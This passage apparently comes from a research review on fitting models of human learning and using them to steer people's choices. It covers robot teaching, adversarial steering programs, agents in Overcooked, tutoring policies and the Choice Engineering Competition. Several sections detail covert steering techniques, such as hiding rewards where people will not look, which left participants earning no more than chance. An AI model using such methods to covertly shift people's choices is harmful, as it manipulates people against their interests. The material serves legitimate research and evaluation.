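To test the method with people, Tian and colleagues had participants steer a real seven-joint robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. Participants had to reach four goals on a table, tracing a diamond. Software gave the arm a bias in one of two directions, as if each participant were meeting a new robot. Twelve people learned to control the arm without help, which supplied the data for fitting the rule. Ten others took part in the test. Each used the arm with teaching under one bias and without teaching under the other, in random order, for three demonstrations of about a minute per bias.

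The researchers gauged how well participants understood the arm by measuring how far each command was from the best command for the true arm. Commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching (F(1, 19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The teaching robot exaggerated the arm's bias at first, which took participants further off course, but their later paths were closer to the ideal than those of people who learned alone.

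Participants' ratings of their own performance (p = 0.689) and of their understanding of the robot (p = 0.299) did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so a designer relying on these ratings would have missed the benefit. Tian and colleagues suggest that the interactions were too short for people to notice it.

The human study compared teaching with no teaching, so we can't tell from it how much the fitted rule contributed. The simulations included a robot that pushed at random, but the human study did not, and neither included a robot that planned with a plausible but wrong rule. Perhaps anyone who experienced an exaggerated bias early on would have learned faster, whatever rule the robot used to choose it. Testing this would have required a third group of sessions in which the robot planned with, say, a hand-written error-correction rule and a guessed learning rate.

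### Networks that imitate people's choices

Psychologists have fitted flexible learning rules to much larger groups. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice in a two-option bandit. The data came from 67 patients with depression or bipolar depression and 34 healthy people. The network's memory serves as the internal state, and researchers don't have to decide in advance what it should contain.

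In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan then used networks of this kind to steer people. They first fitted a network to the behavior of people doing a task normally. Next, they froze that network and trained a second program to steer it towards a target. Finally, they ran the second program on new people, while the first network tracked each person's choices and gave the second program an estimate of their state.

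In the first task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and the program secretly decided in advance which choices would be rewarded. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward only the target, the square it was steering people toward. It assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them. The researchers fitted the network to 484 people and tested the program on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. The fitted network had chosen it 76.4% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the network overstated the program's influence by about a third.

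The same study includes a small cross-test. The researchers also fitted a network to 1,000 simulated error-correction learners and trained a steering program on it, without giving the program the learners' rule. The entries below show how often each learner chose the target.

| Learner | Program built for error-correction learners | Program built for people |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correction learner | 73.4% | 55.2% |
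| Network fitted to people | 58.1% | 76.4% |

A program built for the wrong learner loses more than two thirds of its influence. The relevant entry for planning with people is the 58.1% for a program that was planned with an error-correction rule and run on the network that imitates people. That program still works, but only slightly. This comparison is simulated, because the researchers never ran the error-correction program on real participants.

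In the other two tasks the influence was smaller or harder to express as a percentage. In one, 139 people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The program could control only when the rare symbols appeared, and it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people invested money with a program that could return any share of the tripled sum. A program designed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. A second program, designed to equalize earnings, narrowed the gap between the players. Dezfouli and colleagues found that both programs did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

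### Hidden strategies and recorded play

An agent can also predict a person without giving any meaning to her internal state. In 2020 Xie and colleagues introduced a method called LILI, in which the agent compresses its recent experience of a partner into a short list of numbers, the hidden strategy. It learns how its actions tend to change this strategy from one encounter to the next, and it chooses actions that lead to strategies that benefit it. The method needs no theory of how people learn, but, as Tian and colleagues note, the agent cannot aim to give the person a correct picture of anything, because none of the numbers stands for a belief about the agent.

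Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method was trained and tested on scripted partners, has to learn by interacting, and assumes partners change only between encounters. Their own agents learn entirely from recordings of people playing *Overcooked* with other people. In the game, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver.

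The agent learns to estimate the long-run value of each action from the recordings. The danger is that it overrates actions that the recordings never show. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty:

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

where the sum runs over every possible action a in situation s. Suppose the recorded action has an estimated value of 5, and an action nobody tried has 9. The penalty is then 4.0. If the estimate for the untried action falls to 3, the penalty is only 0.13. Fitting therefore pulls down high values that have no support in the data.

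In the first experiment, the agent learned from 25 recorded games to pursue a new goal, double points for soups that the human partner delivered. It learned to put a plate on the counter near the partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. No recording contained this strategy. The agent combined behaviour from different games. In some, a player put down a plate after picking it up by mistake, and in others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be close. With ten human partners, the agent scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings and one trained by playing against copies of itself.

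The second experiment added a hidden strategy that the agent re-estimated during the game from the last few steps. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, but the partner did not know this. The agent learned to stand in the way when its partner headed for the onions and to return to its own work when the partner turned to the tomatoes. It outscored an adapted version of LILI and an agent that received the same history without a separate estimate of the strategy.

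To check where the gain came from, Hong and colleagues also paired each agent with a scripted cook who always fetches onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the advantage with people must have depended on the people changing. Their other evidence is weaker. Scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but players need time to cook the first soup, so some of that rise would happen with any partner.

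### What a learning rule has to remember

The error-correction rule stores only one number per option. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested whether any rule that does this can describe people. They recorded 862 people making 617,871 choices in a four-option bandit whose payoffs, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over time. They fitted every model to 80% of the people and scored it on people left out of the fitting. The score is roughly the typical probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so random guessing scores 25%.

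| Model | Score with new people |
|---|---|
| Best error-correction model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, any update formula | 60.8% |
| Update can also depend on the other options' values | 65.4% |
| Separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

The best of dozens of error-correction models included forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. To build the second model in the table, Eckstein and colleagues kept this structure but used neural networks to learn the formulas. This brought almost no improvement, and the learned formula was close to ordinary error correction. So the fault lies in the information the rule stores, and a designer would gain little by trying more formulas for updating the same four estimates.

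The remaining gap between 60.6% and 68.3% adds up over one game of 150 choices, favouring the memory model by roughly 60 million to 1.

People were more likely to stay with an option whose payoff was improving, as if they expected the rise to continue. The simple rules don't reproduce this pattern. If two options paid the same last time, an error-correction learner prefers the one whose payoff has just fallen. Suppose she starts from an estimate of 50 with a learning rate of 0.5, and an option paid 60 points last time. If it had paid 40 the time before, her estimate is now 52.5. If it had paid 80, her estimate is 62.5. The memory model reproduced people's preference for improving options and their long runs of a single choice, which averaged 6.9 in a row against 4.5 for the second model in the table.

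In the memory model, the same payoff can raise an option's value a lot or a little depending on past rewards, and the difference can take several dozen rounds to fade. If this model is right, an ensemble of error-correction rules with different learning rates would not contain the true rule, however many rates the designer listed. Huang and colleagues' assumption that a learner's next change depends only on her present behaviour and the current rewards would also fail, and adding the last few steps to the state might not fix this.

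The finding is about prediction, and a rule that predicts most choices correctly may still support a good plan for influencing people. The participants also all did the same abstract task. The unrestricted network's advantage grew with the number of people in the training set, so with a dozen participants, error correction may be the best rule a designer can fit. Even so, the result agrees with the cross-test by Dezfouli and colleagues, where a plan built for error correction lost most of its effect when used on a network fitted to people.

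### When steering changes the rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. The Lucas critique was about economic forecasts, but it also applies to any agent that fits a learning rule to data from people nobody was trying to influence and then uses that rule to influence people.

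Suppose the pupils in a tutor's records received rewards at irregular times and learned at a rate of 0.5. The tutor now rewards every attempt. A pupil who notices this discounts the rewards and learns at a rate of 0.1, so four rewards fall as far short as they did with the slow pupil. More records of the same kind would only have made the tutor more confident in the 0.5 rate.

A fitted rule can also fail without any such reaction, because steering takes people into situations that the records do not cover. Dezfouli and colleagues call this problem covariate shift. They kept their networks small to reduce it, and they suggest steering people, adding the new data, refitting and steering again until the plan works. They conjecture that this will often converge. It should help when people's learning rule is stable and the data are merely incomplete. But if people react to being steered, each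 refit describes how they responded to the previous plan, and the next plan may change them again.

The gap between 76.4% in simulation and 70% with people may be an effect of this kind. The researchers suggest that a difference between the two groups of participants could explain it, and the planner's usual tendency to overestimate how well its chosen plan will work could also account for some of it.

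*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, using tiny networks of four units to describe people's choices. When one option repeatedly gives no reward, the network settles into a preference. Under reward schedules designed to steer people, this preference changed sign, from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale. At face value, this means that people follow a different learning rule when they are steered than when they are left alone. But a small network only approximates a person, and fitting it may produce different approximations of the same rule when the rewards differ.

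The remedy is to include some influence in the data. Tian and colleagues did this in their simulations, where the robot's random pushes were meant to show how people's internal states change under many conditions. But their 12 human participants learned without assistance, so the robot later pushed people in ways that were absent from the data used to fit the rule. The teaching still worked, which suggests that nobody reacted badly to it in a session of a few minutes. For their second experiment, Hong and colleagues told one player about the bonus for tomatoes and told the other that information was missing, so the recordings contained both attempts at influence and people's responses to them.

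### A rule for one task

A fitted rule is specific to the task it was fitted on. The network in the robot-arm study outputs estimates of that arm's responsiveness and lag, so it can't describe how the same person would learn to drive a wheelchair. Dezfouli and colleagues needed a new network for each of their three tasks, fitted to data from 484, 770 and 232 people. A rule such as error correction transfers much more easily, because a designer can reuse the formula and estimate only the learning rate.

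Tian and colleagues hope to combine the strengths of flexible networks and cognitive theories. Eckstein and colleagues do this by starting from a simple rule, replacing one part at a time with a network, and keeping only the replacements that improve predictions for new people. A designer can learn from this method which part of the assumed rule is wrong, but not from fitting a single large network.

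### When the choice rule is wrong

All these methods infer beliefs from actions, so an error in the assumed choice rule distorts the fitted learning rule. Suppose a group of pupils learn at a rate of 0.5 and choose with probabilities proportional to exp(3q), but the tutor assumes exp(10q), which is less random. If the tutor fits a learning rate to their choices after one, two, three and four rewards, the best-fitting rate with plenty of data is about 0.34, because the tutor mistakes the extra randomness for slow learning.

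The error affects the tutor's plan. At a learning rate of 0.34, a pupil seems to need six rewards to reach 0.9, so the tutor gives two more than necessary. It then predicts that she will choose the new method 98% of the time, but she chooses it 81% of the time. Refitting the learning rate cannot fix this, because the error is in another part of the model.

Such errors are harder to notice with a flexible network than with a single learning rate. Tian and colleagues warn, for example, that their transformer will learn a rule that compensates if people are short-sighted, and that the robot may then influence them in unintended ways. Their model also assumes that people don't resist, so if someone notices the robot's pushes and works against them, the fitting procedure will treat her resistance as a belief about the arm.

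Researchers can partly check a fitted learning rule by measuring something they did not use to fit it. Eckstein and colleagues found that a memory variable in their model predicted how quickly people responded, although they had not given the model any response times. A tutor could ask some pupils how good they think the new method is and compare their answers with the fitted rule's estimates of their opinions.

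### Differences between people

A rule fitted to a few people may miss some kinds of learner entirely. If one person in ten learns in an unusual way, a sample of 12 has a 28% chance of including no one who learns that way. Tian and colleagues' participants were also alike in ways that probably matter for learning to control a machine. All were between 18 and 34 and had technical backgrounds, and 10 of the 12 who supplied the data were men.

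Larger samples do not solve the problem if the designer still fits a single rule. Eckstein and colleagues did this with 690 people, and they acknowledge that some of the memory model's advantage might come from differences between people. A network with memory could recognise the kind of learner from her early choices, as in the assistive bandit. Their additional analyses indicate that this does not explain their main results. The ability would still be useful to an agent that plans with the rule, because the network would partly identify the learner during the interaction.

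People also differ in how easily they can be steered. George and colleagues report that 36% of their subjects resisted, and that these people were nearly indifferent between the options before the steering began. More generally, behaviour before the steering predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. A short period of observation would therefore identify some of the people a plan is likely to fail with but miss many others.

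## Testing the plan on real people

A plan that does well with simulated learners may still fail with people. Simulated learners follow a rule that somebody chose or fitted, and if the plan relies on the same rule, the simulation can't reveal the rule's errors. Researchers in two fields have tested enough plans on people to show how often this matters. Designers of teaching programs have run these tests since 1962, and researchers who study repeated choices have run a competition in which rival plans steered more than 3,000 people through the same task.

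### Scoring a teaching policy under several student models

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, propose a check to run before any trial. The matrix has a row for each teaching policy and a column for each student model. A student model is a formula for how pupils learn, which the designer has fitted to records of earlier pupils. Each cell holds the result the policy would get if pupils learned as that model describes. A designer who wants to replace the current lesson looks for a policy that beats it in every column.

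This cross-test helps the designer decide whether a policy deserves a trial, so it includes the current lesson and any policies that come from teachers' experience instead of a model.

Suppose a pupil has only one of two fraction skills, and a lesson has room for ten problems. Each problem on a skill she lacks gives her a 20% chance of acquiring it. In the first student model, she never forgets. In the second, each problem on one skill gives her a 10% chance of losing the other. The entries are the average number of skills she has at the end.

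| Teaching policy | She never forgets | She forgets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten problems on the missing skill | 1.89 | 1.24 |
| Alternate between the two skills | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Four on the missing skill, one on the other, then repeat | 1.83 | 1.31 |

A planner using the first model gives all ten problems to the missing skill and predicts a gain of 0.22 over alternating. If pupils forget, that policy does slightly worse than alternating. The third policy beats alternating in both columns, so it is the better candidate for a trial, even though it is not the best for a pupil who never forgets.

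Doroudi and colleagues applied the matrix to a failure of their own. They had derived an adaptive policy for a computer fractions tutor from a single student model, and simulations with that model predicted that pupils would do better with it than with a baseline policy. In the experiment with real pupils, the two policies did not differ significantly. Using the matrix beforehand would have given them reason to doubt the prediction, because the predicted advantage depended on using the same model both to derive the policy and to simulate the pupils.

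In a second case, a concept-learning task from earlier work, Doroudi and colleagues show that the matrix can also pick out a policy that does help. But in both cases they already knew the experiment's result. The same team later used the matrix in advance, to choose a simple policy for another experiment with the fractions tutor. Several student models predicted that it would beat the baseline, but the experiment again found no significant difference. Afterwards the team identified two likely reasons. The new pupils were quite different from those in the records, and the new experiment presented the problems in a different order. All the student models in the matrix were based on the same old records, so they shared those gaps.

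### Checking a policy against records of real pupils

A designer can also estimate how a new policy would have done by reweighting old sessions, which requires no student model. Suppose the existing program gave a hard problem in 20% of sessions, chosen at random, and an easy one in the rest. Pupils succeeded in 50% of the hard sessions and 70% of the easy ones, or 66% overall. If a new policy would give hard problems 60% of the time, each hard session counts three times and each easy session half, which gives an estimated success rate of 58%.

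*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) reports how far the two methods can disagree. One policy chose the difficulty of problems using a Rasch model, which predicts a pupil's chance of success from her ability and the problem's difficulty. The model put the policy's score at 0.787, well above the existing program's 0.641. Reweighting the records gave 0.537, below the existing program's score. Apparently the model predicted that pupils would gain from harder problems, and the records did not support this.

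The low figure doesn't prove that the policy is bad, because the existing program had assigned a narrow range of difficulties whatever a pupil's ability, so few recorded sessions resembled what the new policy would do. Reweighting works best when the old program sometimes varied its choices at random. In 2014, Mandel and colleagues used a version of the method to choose a policy for an educational game. In the trial that followed, players completed more levels under it than under a random policy or one designed by an expert, but the trial did not establish whether they learned more.

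### The record of learned teaching policies

A learned teaching policy is one that a computer derives from data on students, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its choices by trial and error. *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) cites an earlier review in which at least one learned policy did significantly better than every policy it was compared with in 21 of 36 experiments with real learners.

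The 36 appears to be a mistake. The reviewers write that they found 41 experiments, and their breakdown adds up to 40:

| Result | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A learned policy beat every alternative | 21 |
| No overall difference, but weaker students gained | 4 |
| A learned policy beat some alternatives but not all | 4 |
| No significant difference | 10 |
| An alternative beat the learned policy | 1 |

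The success rate is therefore 51% to 53%, not 58%. Even this range is probably too high, since researchers are less likely to publish trials that show no effect.

Most of the successes came from simple tasks. Learned policies succeeded in 11 of 14 experiments on memorising pairs, such as foreign words and their translations. They never clearly succeeded when they had to order topics that build on one another, as the topics in most school subjects do. When they chose between types of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem, they succeeded in four of ten experiments and helped only weaker students in another four.

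The reviewers attribute part of this pattern to the psychological models available. Researchers have well-tested models of how people forget word pairs, and policies built on the better memory models did better with students. Planners have no comparable model of how learning one topic prepares a pupil for the next. In the only experiment where an alternative beat the learned policy, the alternative was based on a more sophisticated memory model that the researchers had not fitted to data.

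Several successful teams had also tested their policies under more than one student model. The threshold rule for spaced review, for example, had done well in simulations under two models of memory before Lindsey and colleagues found in a trial that it beat two simpler ways of scheduling vocabulary. In at least three of the experiments that found no difference, including the one with the fractions tutor, the researchers had simulated their policy with a single model, which overestimated how well the policy would work.

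Some of the successes were partly due to weak comparisons. Of the 24 experiments that the reviewers counted as finding a benefit, either overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random choices or other unproven policies. Only about a third of the experiments that found no benefit used such weak comparisons. Results were also worse outside the laboratory. In 15 classroom experiments, only three learned policies clearly succeeded, and four more helped weaker students. The conditions that favor success tend to occur together, because a laboratory experiment on foreign words usually has a simple task, a good memory model and students with no prior knowledge, so we can't tell from the review how much each one contributes.

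Two later trials fit the same pattern. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) reports one of them, in which a program chose which kind of help to give students in six online science courses. The researchers randomly assigned more than 166,000 practice sessions either to a learned policy or to help picked at random. The learned policy did better in every course. Students who retried a question were right 5.2% to 15.0% more often, and the share of successful sessions rose by 1.1% to 4.3%.

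Riedmann and colleagues set a harder test by comparing a learned policy with a sequence designed by experts in educational psychology. In their reading app for primary-school children, a cartoon owl responds to mistakes with feedback, a hint or the solution. The policy chose the response in one version of the app, and the experts' sequence determined it in the other. After five weeks, the 56 children read significantly better, but the study found no difference between the two versions. If the groups were equal in size, a trial this small would usually detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for either version.

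### Students simulated by language models

Trials with pupils are slow and expensive, so many researchers now test tutors on language models that play the student. They usually check whether these simulated students' replies look real. *PEARL* (2026), which trains a tutor to guide students with questions, cut off 1,000 real tutoring conversations just before the student's reply and had each simulator write the reply. For two of the simulators, the simulated replies could be distinguished from real ones 63% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

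That is a fairly close imitation, but only of one reply at a time. A simulated pupil can make a convincing mistake with fractions and then respond to correction as no child would, for example by never making the mistake again. A tutor that plans several lessons ahead depends on how the simulated pupil responds to correction. *PEARL* also tested its tutor with all three simulators, and the tutor scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the model it started from with each one. But the scores measure the quality of the tutoring, not what a student has learned from it.

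Language models seem to learn differently from people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared them with 110 people on tasks of 100 choices each. The models and the people showed similar biases, but the models' choices changed differently with experience. A designer who checked only for the biases would miss this difference and conclude that the simulation was sound.

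*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on these tutors, describes simulated students that combine records of real pupils with a theory of how knowledge develops. These can reproduce pupils' errors, the growth of their knowledge and their responses to teaching over a longer period. The survey warns that their accuracy may depend heavily on the pupils, subject and records the designer used. The same problem caused the second experiment with the fractions tutor to fail. The survey also covers simulated students that try to trick a tutor into giving away answers. These are useful for testing safety, but ordinary pupils may behave quite differently.

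Even a simulated learner that closely fits human data may misrepresent how people learn. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted an error-correction rule to choices made by a simulated Bayesian learner. The fitted rule appeared to learn faster from good news about its own choices than from bad news, a bias that psychologists often report in people. The Bayesian learner has no such bias, but its learning rate shrinks, which can look like bias when the fitted rule has constant rates. If pupils learned like the Bayesian learner, a tutor that planned with the fitted rule would expect them to discount disappointments that they in fact take fully into account.

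### The Choice Engineering Competition

If several learning rules fit the same choices, a researcher can compare them by planning with each and testing which plan steers people best. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to do this. The competition was also meant to test whether steering people with a quantitative model of choice (choice engineering) works better than steering them by psychological intuition (choice architecture).

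Each participant made 100 choices between two options and tried to collect as many rewards as possible, each worth one cent. After each choice, participants learned whether they had earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have given one. Each entry set when rewards would be available on each side, with exactly 25 on the target side and 25 on the other, so neither side was better overall. An entry's score was the average share of choices for the target side, which would be 50% if steering had no effect.

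The competition had two tracks. Entries in the fixed track set out all 50 rewards in advance and used the same schedule for everyone. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules, so an entrant needed either a model to search them with or a good idea of what would work. Entries in the adaptive track were programs that could place the next reward in response to what the person had done so far.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and matched each with one entry. They used a method called successive rejects, which drops the weakest entries in stages and assigns more people to those that remain.

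### Two models of the participant

Dan and Loewenstein's first example of a model is Q-learning, which combines the error-correction rule described earlier with a tendency to choose the option with the higher estimate. An engineer simulates such a learner, tries many reward schedules on it, and keeps the one that leads it to choose the target most often.

The second is CATIE, which stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration. According to Technion UK (2025), Ori Plonsky designed it with Ido Erev. It combines four tendencies:

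- **Contingent average.** The person remembers what an option paid on earlier occasions when the recent sequence of events was the same.
- **Trend.** She responds to whether an option's payoffs have been rising or falling.
- **Inertia.** She repeats her last choice.
- **Exploration.** She tries an option to see what happens.

The contingent average is the largest departure from Q-learning. Suppose an option has paid 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Its ordinary average is 0.4, but a 1 followed each earlier 0, so the contingent average after a 0 is 1 and the person expects a reward. If an error-correction learner with a learning rate of 0.5 keeps choosing this option, her estimate eventually swings between about 0.67 after a reward and 0.33 after a miss, so she values the option least just before it pays. The trend tendency also has some independent support, since Eckstein and colleagues found that people are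 more likely to stay with an option whose payoff is improving.

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein ran several schedules on a simulated Q-learner. The entries show how often she chose the target.

| Schedule | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition: all the target's rewards first, all the others last | 55% | not tested |
| Planned for a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
| Planned for a CATIE learner | 53% | 52% |

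The schedule planned for the wrong model did worse than the simple intuition. In the adaptive version, the wrong model eliminated nearly all the influence. A designer relying on this simulation would have entered the Q-learning schedule.

The order was reversed with real people. Technion UK reports that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective, significantly outperforming schedules based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. It probably scored about 65%, judging from the gap between it and the best adaptive entry described below. The competition schedules may not be the same as those in the simulation. Still, the schedule that worked best on simulated learners was the one planned with the same model that simulated them, and a simulation of this kind can't be relied on to show more than that.

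### The entry built on a liking for patterns

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' report, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method of steering people in their task. But the best score in the competition went to an adaptive entry that used no quantitative model, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem submitted two slightly different versions of the entry. Participants chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other, or 69.8% for the two combined.

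The entry is called RaCaS, for "regularity as carrot and stick". At first the target side gives a reward every second time the person picks it, then every third, fourth and fifth time, with rewards becoming slightly more frequent again towards the end. If she tries the other side, the pattern pauses until she commits to the target again. The program places most of the other side's rewards in rounds where the target is also rewarded and she is likely to stay with it, and the rest in the last few rounds.

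The idea came from informal tests. In *Behind RaCaS*, the designers recall that colleagues who tried their fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy feeling they understand a pattern and will stick with an option that has one.

The two results are compatible because they come from different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a 2023 preprint by the organisers that describes the fixed track, and CATIE's win there is consistent with the organisers' conclusion. The confidence intervals for RaCaS's lead over the best fixed schedule run from 2 to 8 points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. A lead of about five points doesn't show that intuition is better than modelling, because an adaptive entry can respond to people's choices as they make them, which a fixed schedule can't do. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, letting the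 Q-learning schedule adapt was enough to raise its score from 64% to 70%.

In the fixed track, the designers of RaCaS also entered a schedule based on intuition. It put the target's rewards early and hid the other rewards where people were unlikely to look. It scored about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. CATIE may therefore have outperformed the intuitive schedules as a group without clearly beating this one, the best of them.

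The adaptive steering program that Dezfouli and colleagues built from a fitted network also reached 70% under the same limit on rewards. The comparison is rough because their participants were different from those in the competition, but it suggests that a fitted model and a good psychological idea can be about equally effective. A direct test would randomly assign participants to RaCaS or to an adaptive program planned with CATIE.

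It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from people liking patterns. Because the program hid the other side's rewards, people who tried that side often found nothing, and their choices of the target were rewarded more often. An ordinary error-correction learner would come to prefer the target too. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a taste for predictability from a sense of control or an aversion to risk. CATIE might also predict some of the effect, since a contingent average picks up the alternating rewards at the start.

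Steering people lowered their earnings. RaCaS participants earned about 25.4 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the sides earned 28, and the rest earned 24.6. With the other entries, the corresponding groups earned more, 30.6 and 28.6. The competition scored entries only on the share of choices for the target, so an entry could win even if its participants earned less.

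### Designing a trial that tests the assumed rule

A trial can show whether a plan works and whether its learning rule had anything to do with it, but only if different participants meet plans built on different rules. The robot-arm study by Tian and colleagues lacked such a comparison. A trial of the tutor that rewards pupils for a new method could use four groups, with pupils assigned at random:

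| Group | What the tutor does | What a comparison with it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Gives the ordinary lesson | Whether steering helps at all |
| Rule of thumb | Gives five rewards to everyone | Whether planning is worth the trouble |
| Planned with error correction | Chooses rewards by the simple rule | Whether a more complex rule adds anything |
| Planned with a fitted memory model | Chooses rewards by the complex rule | Whether the fitted rule is useful for planning |

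The rule of thumb should be one a good teacher would accept, because the tutoring trials show that random choices are easy to beat. Before the trial, the designer should also write down what each student model predicts for each group, which amounts to publishing the robust evaluation matrix in advance. If a model predicts that its own plan will win by a wide margin and the plan only ties with the rule of thumb, the plan has failed, but the designer has learned something about the model.

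Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability takes about 175 pupils in each, or 700 for the whole trial. If pupils in the same class discuss the rewards, the designer may have to assign whole classes to one group, which requires many more pupils. Successive rejects, the method the competition used, needs fewer participants, but it collects the least data on the plans that do worst, which are the ones that show which assumed rules are wrong.

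The trial should check for harm as well as gain. A pupil's own result can't show whether the tutor harmed her, because nobody knows how she would have done without it, but the designer can compare the share of pupils in each group who end up below their starting score. The trial should also measure things the plan wasn't designed to improve, such as time spent, enjoyment and how pupils do in their other work, and repeat the test some weeks later. These measures need a control group too. In Riedmann and colleagues' trial, the children's motivation fell in both groups. Without the group that had the expert-designed owl, the fall would have looked like damage done by the learned policy.

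**Results by type of learner.** A designer who looked only at the average result would recommend the four-reward plan for everyone, although it leaves slow pupils worse off. The designer should sort pupils before the trial, for example by having them play a short bandit game and estimating their learning rates from it. Sorting them afterwards is less reliable, since the tutor may already have changed how they behave, and a designer who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that seems to matter. Detecting a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the effects on two equally common types takes about four times as many pupils as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

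A designer who checks a trial's results five times, and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the usual 5% level, will find a difference about 14% of the time even when none exists. When testing for benefits, the simplest remedy is to fix the number of pupils in advance and wait for all their results. Waiting may be unacceptable if the plan could be harming pupils, so the designer needs a stopping rule for harm that allows a check after every pupil.

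Suppose earlier records show that 10% of pupils normally end up below their starting score, and the designer would regard 25% as unacceptable. The designer keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each pupil who ends up worse multiplies it by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5, and each of the others multiplies it by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. The designer stops the group when the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is still 10%, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however often the designer checks the ratio. If the true rate is 25%, the group stops after roughly 35 pupils on average. If six of the first 19 pupils end up worse, that is enough to stop it.

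The rule should run separately for each type of learner in each steered group, or the gains of fast pupils could hide the losses of slow ones. Three steered groups and two types make six checks, and raising the threshold from 20 to 120 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Each check then needs an average of about 55 pupils of that type to detect a rate of 25%.
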